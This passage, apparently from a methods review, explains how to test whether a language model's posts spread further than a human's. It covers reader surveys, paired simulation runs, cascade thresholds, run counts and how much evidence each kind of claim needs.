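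| Buitrago López and colleagues | Fixed chances of sharing | 4% to 45% of accounts | Agents reached, agreement | No campaign accounts | No |
| El and Zou | A language model picks one of two messages | Directly | Choices won | The untrained model | Sales pitches only |
| Usman and Williamson | A language model updates its stance | One account or four | Change in stance | The same number of views from one account | No |

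None of these studies both measures people's responses to an AI-written post and counts how many people share it. The studies that measured people's thresholds used urns, apps and policies. Where wording matters, the readers were mostly language models. Researchers who checked their results against people usually checked single decisions, and only Dozier's villages, the Skype records and the Facebook comparison test the spread itself.

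The studies also conflict. Hitz and colleagues' language models followed their friends too readily, while Shirani and Bayati's simulated voters passed too little on to one another. A stalled cascade stays stalled in Granovetter's and Watts's models but rarely in Macy and Evtushenko's. Olejnik and colleagues' two campaigns contacted the same share of people but moved beliefs by different amounts, so a count of people contacted can't substitute for a measure of changed beliefs. Uplifts from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

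### Fixing the route

If the blood bank wants to know whether a language model writes posts that spread further than the press officer's, the two sets of posts should differ only in their text, because the question is about wording.

To measure the effect of the number of accounts, the tester has to hold exposure fixed instead. Usman and Williamson had either one account or four argue for a position. In both conditions, each of the 12 agents saw exactly one of these posts in each of five rounds, for 60 views in all. On a scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved the agents' stance 0.057 points further than one account did among the smaller models, and 0.040 points less far among the larger ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so extra accounts gave no reliable advantage in this population when they didn't add views. However, each of the four accounts wrote its own version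 of the argument, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the number of accounts.

Too many seeds can also spoil a test of wording. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* points out that a large enough group of initiators sets off large cascades whatever people's thresholds are. Both posts would then reach nearly everyone, so the uplift U would be close to 1.

Comparing one post from each writer shows which post is better, but is weak evidence of which writer is better. To support a claim about the language model, the tester needs perhaps 20 drafts from each writer, picked at random from what each would normally produce. Comparing the model's best draft out of 50 with the press officer's only draft would measure the benefit of having drafts to choose from. Someone should also read the drafts to check which side they support, because *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*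 (2026) warns that a language model assigned to one side of an argument can't be assumed to write for that side.

### Asking people

Next, survey participants each read one draft, chosen at random, and say whether they would share it if none, one, two, five or ten of their 20 neighbours had.

Lazzaro and colleagues' urn experiment is the best model for this step. They cite earlier work in which people who answered for every possible situation behaved much like people who faced only one. Their simulations kept the roughly 7% of answers that fitted no threshold. A test of posts should do the same, because deleting such answers would make the audience seem to follow thresholds more consistently than it does.

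Some participants should answer again a week later about a similar post. The difference between their two sets of answers gives a rough measure of noise, although people who remember what they said will look more consistent than they are. A smaller group should see the post with a working share button, to check whether people act as they said they would.

Language models would be a cheap substitute for the participants, but newer ones still seem to conform too much. A later version of Hitz and colleagues' study adds GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to the original two models, and all five had lower thresholds than people in both choice experiments. This was true even of GPT-5 mini, which gave other people's support for a policy slightly less importance than the human participants did. The human thresholds clustered at both extremes, while the models' were mostly low, so an audience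 of such models would have too few members who hardly ever join in.

### Filling the simulated town

Before using the answers, the tester should run the simulation on cases with known results. Granovetter's two crowds, for example, should end with 100 rioters and one rioter, respectively. This check matters because, as *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* notes, some published findings from older simulations turned out to come from software bugs.

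Each simulated person then gets the answers of a randomly chosen participant. For every run, Lazzaro and colleagues drew 399 sets of answers, with repeats allowed, from their 399 participants. The variation between runs therefore partly reflected how differently another group of 399 people might have answered. The method no longer captures that uncertainty if the town has 10,000 people and the survey had 400. Ten thousand draws from the same 400 sets of answers give nearly the same mix every time, so the runs would agree closely even though the survey is no more precise. For each run, the tester should first draw 400 sets of answers from the original survey, with repeats allowed, and then fill the town from those.

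Lazzaro and colleagues also placed people in the network at random, and they note that real spread may differ if people with low thresholds cluster together. A second set of runs can place these people next to one another to see whether this changes U.

### Giving both posts the same luck

The runs for the two posts should use the same random draws, as well as the same network and seeds. Each participant read only one draft, so nobody has answers for both posts. The tester can still pair answers by sorting each post's list from most to least willing and using one random number to pick the same position in both lists.

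Suppose 10% of readers would share the press officer's post after one neighbour had, and 15% would share the language model's. If Ana's random number is 0.12, she gets the answer 12% of the way down each post's list, so one sharing neighbour is enough for the model's post but not for the press officer's. If her number is 0.30, she needs more than one for either. This pairing doesn't change either post's expected reach. It only removes differences that would arise if one post happened to get a town of readers who share more readily.

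### Below, inside and above the window

Whether a better post helps depends on where the town lies relative to the cascade window, so a test needs more than one setting. The table gives the branching number for towns with simple random networks in which everyone has a threshold of 0.18. With noise, people who would otherwise wait for two or more neighbours to share have a 10% chance of sharing after the first one does. With a feed, each sharer leads to an average of 0.3 additional sharers at random places in the town (the 0.3 is an invented figure).

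| Average degree | Strict thresholds | With noise | With a feed | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (below the window) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 (inside) | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.31 | 2.40 |
| 8 (above) | 0.34 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 1.49 |

Below the window, where the town has too few links, the feed raises the branching number above 1, while noise changes almost nothing. Above the window, noise is enough to start large cascades, but this feed is not.

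A sound test needs a separate control for the ranking step. Usman and Williamson compared agents who saw a feed ranked by likes with agents who saw no posts from others. The feed made the agents' final posts slightly more alike in wording, but the researchers can't tell whether the ranking or just reading other posts was responsible, so they recommend adding an unranked feed. The length of the feed also matters. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reports that, in a simulated debate about AI regulation, showing agents ten recommended posts instead of five raised the share of interactions within the same camp from about 54% to 57%.

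### Reporting every run

Suppose that in a town of 10,000, a post reaches either about six people or about 9,000. The press officer's post reaches the larger number in 10% of runs and the language model's in 15%. Average reach is then about 905 and 1,355, so U is 1.5. A post that reached 1,355 people every time would have the same average as the model's, but a blood bank with a fixed number of appointments would much prefer it.

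This problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Cognitive cascades* describes threshold cascades among 500 simulated people whose links were partly local and partly random. The cascades succeeded, but they varied widely between runs.

A tester should therefore report the result of every run, the share of runs that became large, and the typical sizes of small and large cascades. The tester has to set the cut-off for "large", perhaps 10% of the town, before the runs begin, so that it can't be chosen afterwards to make the AI look better. If the test also measures beliefs, the tester should report how widely they vary across the population, since *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* found that a stable-looking average can hide large changes within it.

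When nearly all runs reach almost no one, or nearly all reach almost everyone, U will be near 1 however different the posts are. It then shows only that the setting can't separate the posts. Lazzaro and colleagues saw this pattern when they added long links to their networks. The links made little difference to products that stalled or that nearly everyone adopted anyway, and helped most in between.

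### How many runs

If reach is usually tiny or huge, the main quantity to compare is the share of runs that become large. For independent runs, the number needed for each post is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 10% to 15%,

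n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

So the test needs about 680 runs for each post. Detecting a rise from 10% to only 12.5% would take about 2,500. The test beds built on language models used two to 13 repetitions of each setting. That can be enough for an average belief score, which varies little between runs. But 13 runs of each post would produce, on average, only about one large cascade for the press officer and two for the model.

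Pairing the runs can considerably reduce the number of runs needed. In the best case, every run that takes off for the press officer's post also takes off for the model's. The two posts then differ in only 5% of pairs, always in the model's favour, and about 160 pairs are enough. Pairing doesn't reduce the number if it doesn't make the two results more alike.

The sample size must be the number of independent runs, not the number of posts or people. Usman and Williamson's main experiment produced 35,616 posts, but they based their statistics on 112 matched sets of runs.

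More runs reduce random error and bring the estimate closer to the model's expected result, but they don't make the model more accurate. In the town with an average degree of 6.5, noise of 10% cut the uplift of the AI's third version from about 1,200 to 1.6. If real people are that noisy, a million runs with strict thresholds would produce an estimate that was precise but wrong.

The same applies to errors in the survey. In a random network where everyone has ten neighbours, the branching number is nine times the share of people who would act after one neighbour. Suppose 40 of 400 readers say they would share at that point. The 95% interval for this share runs from about 7% to 13%, so the branching number could be from 0.64 to 1.16. The survey is too small to show whether the post is above or below the tipping point of 1, and more computing can't change that. With 10,000 readers and the same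 share, the range would shrink to between 0.85 and 0.95.

### What each claim needs

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* argues that stronger claims from a simulation need stronger checks, with exploratory work needing the least checking and policy advice the most. Claims about how far AI can spread a message fall into four grades.

The weakest claim is about **mechanism**, such as that a small cut in thresholds can make a message's reach jump. To show that this can happen, a study needs working code, a clear rule and enough variation in the settings to find out when the jump disappears. Because several different rules can produce the same overall pattern, only an experiment on people can show that it happens among them. A simulated audience is not a substitute because language models can't be assumed to share the mechanisms behind human behaviour, as Peng and colleagues stress.

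Ranking messages or systems requires the survey, with many drafts from each writer, but not always an accurate network. If readers are at least as willing to share the model's post as the press officer's at every level of peer activity, the model's post has at least as great an expected reach in any network where posts travel only between neighbours and nobody withdraws a share. The order becomes uncertain when readers are more willing to share one post at some levels of peer activity and the other post at other levels. For example, they might be more willing to share a funny post on sight but a serious one after five friends have shared it. The tester then has to show that the order holds across the plausible networks and levels of noise.

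A ranking that comes from language models needs more checks. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims*, giving two GPT-5.2 agents the same persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph shifted how often they cooperated in a game by 76 points. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) adds that results from language models can change when researchers repeat a test. The tester should therefore try several formats and models, record the exact versions, and repeat the test later.

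The **size of an uplift** depends on the network, the noise, the feed and the number of people who would never share, all of which a ranking can ignore. The tester needs a measurement or a plausible range for each, and has to report the full range of U that results. If U runs from 1.6 to 1,200, quoting only a middle value would be misleading. The simulation should also reproduce the sizes of real cascades for posts that were not used to build it.

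A **forecast for a named platform** needs the most evidence. The tester has to know how the platform currently ranks posts, publish predictions before the posts go out, and compare those predictions with the results for many posts. A simulation can be called a digital twin without this evidence. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulation calibrated to Telegram, points out that the case study for an earlier "twin", Y Social, included no comparison with data from the platform it copied. Usman and Williamson explicitly decline to predict effects on Snapchat, Instagram or X.

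Even a comparison with real data can mislead. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested several kinds of simulator on three hateful cascades and one harmless one from Bluesky. All the simulators had the same ceiling on reach, set by the part of the network they included. A simulator that exaggerates spread could look accurate because it had no users left to reach, so the simulators' errors in absolute cascade size can't be fairly compared.

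### Is a simple model enough?

One view is that none of this effort is needed for a stress test, in which the tester looks for conditions under which a conclusion fails. Usman and Williamson defend their test bed in roughly these terms, as a way to disprove or narrow claims about threats before anyone pays for human studies or exposes people to risk. A simple threshold model suits this job even better because it runs in seconds and is easy to inspect.

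*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* makes the case against, repeating an old criticism that simulations without proper validation are "void of meaning". It finds that many of the 35 studies it reviewed judged their simulations only by whether the agents seemed believable. On this view, a simulation that nobody has compared with the world mostly reproduces its designer's assumptions.

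The criticism is too strong for simple models used to test an argument. Granovetter's two crowds match no real riot, but they prove that the same change in one person can give an uplift of 1 or 100. They are a counterexample to inferring persuasiveness from reach alone, and data from a real platform could not change that. The same review allows for such models when it accepts that a model needs the accuracy its intended purpose requires.

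But the criticism does hold for reassuring results. Suppose a developer runs an AI campaign in 50 simulated towns and it fails in all of them. That is reassuring only if at least some of the towns resemble the real one. If all 50 use strict thresholds and real people behave more noisily, all 50 results could be wrong in the same direction. A stress test with an unvalidated model can overturn a claim or give a reason to look harder, but it can't rule out the risk.

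A threshold model also can't compare two pieces of writing without an estimate of how each one's wording affects readers. Surveying a few thousand readers to measure that effect costs more than simulating cascades, but only the survey adds new information about what the AI wrote.
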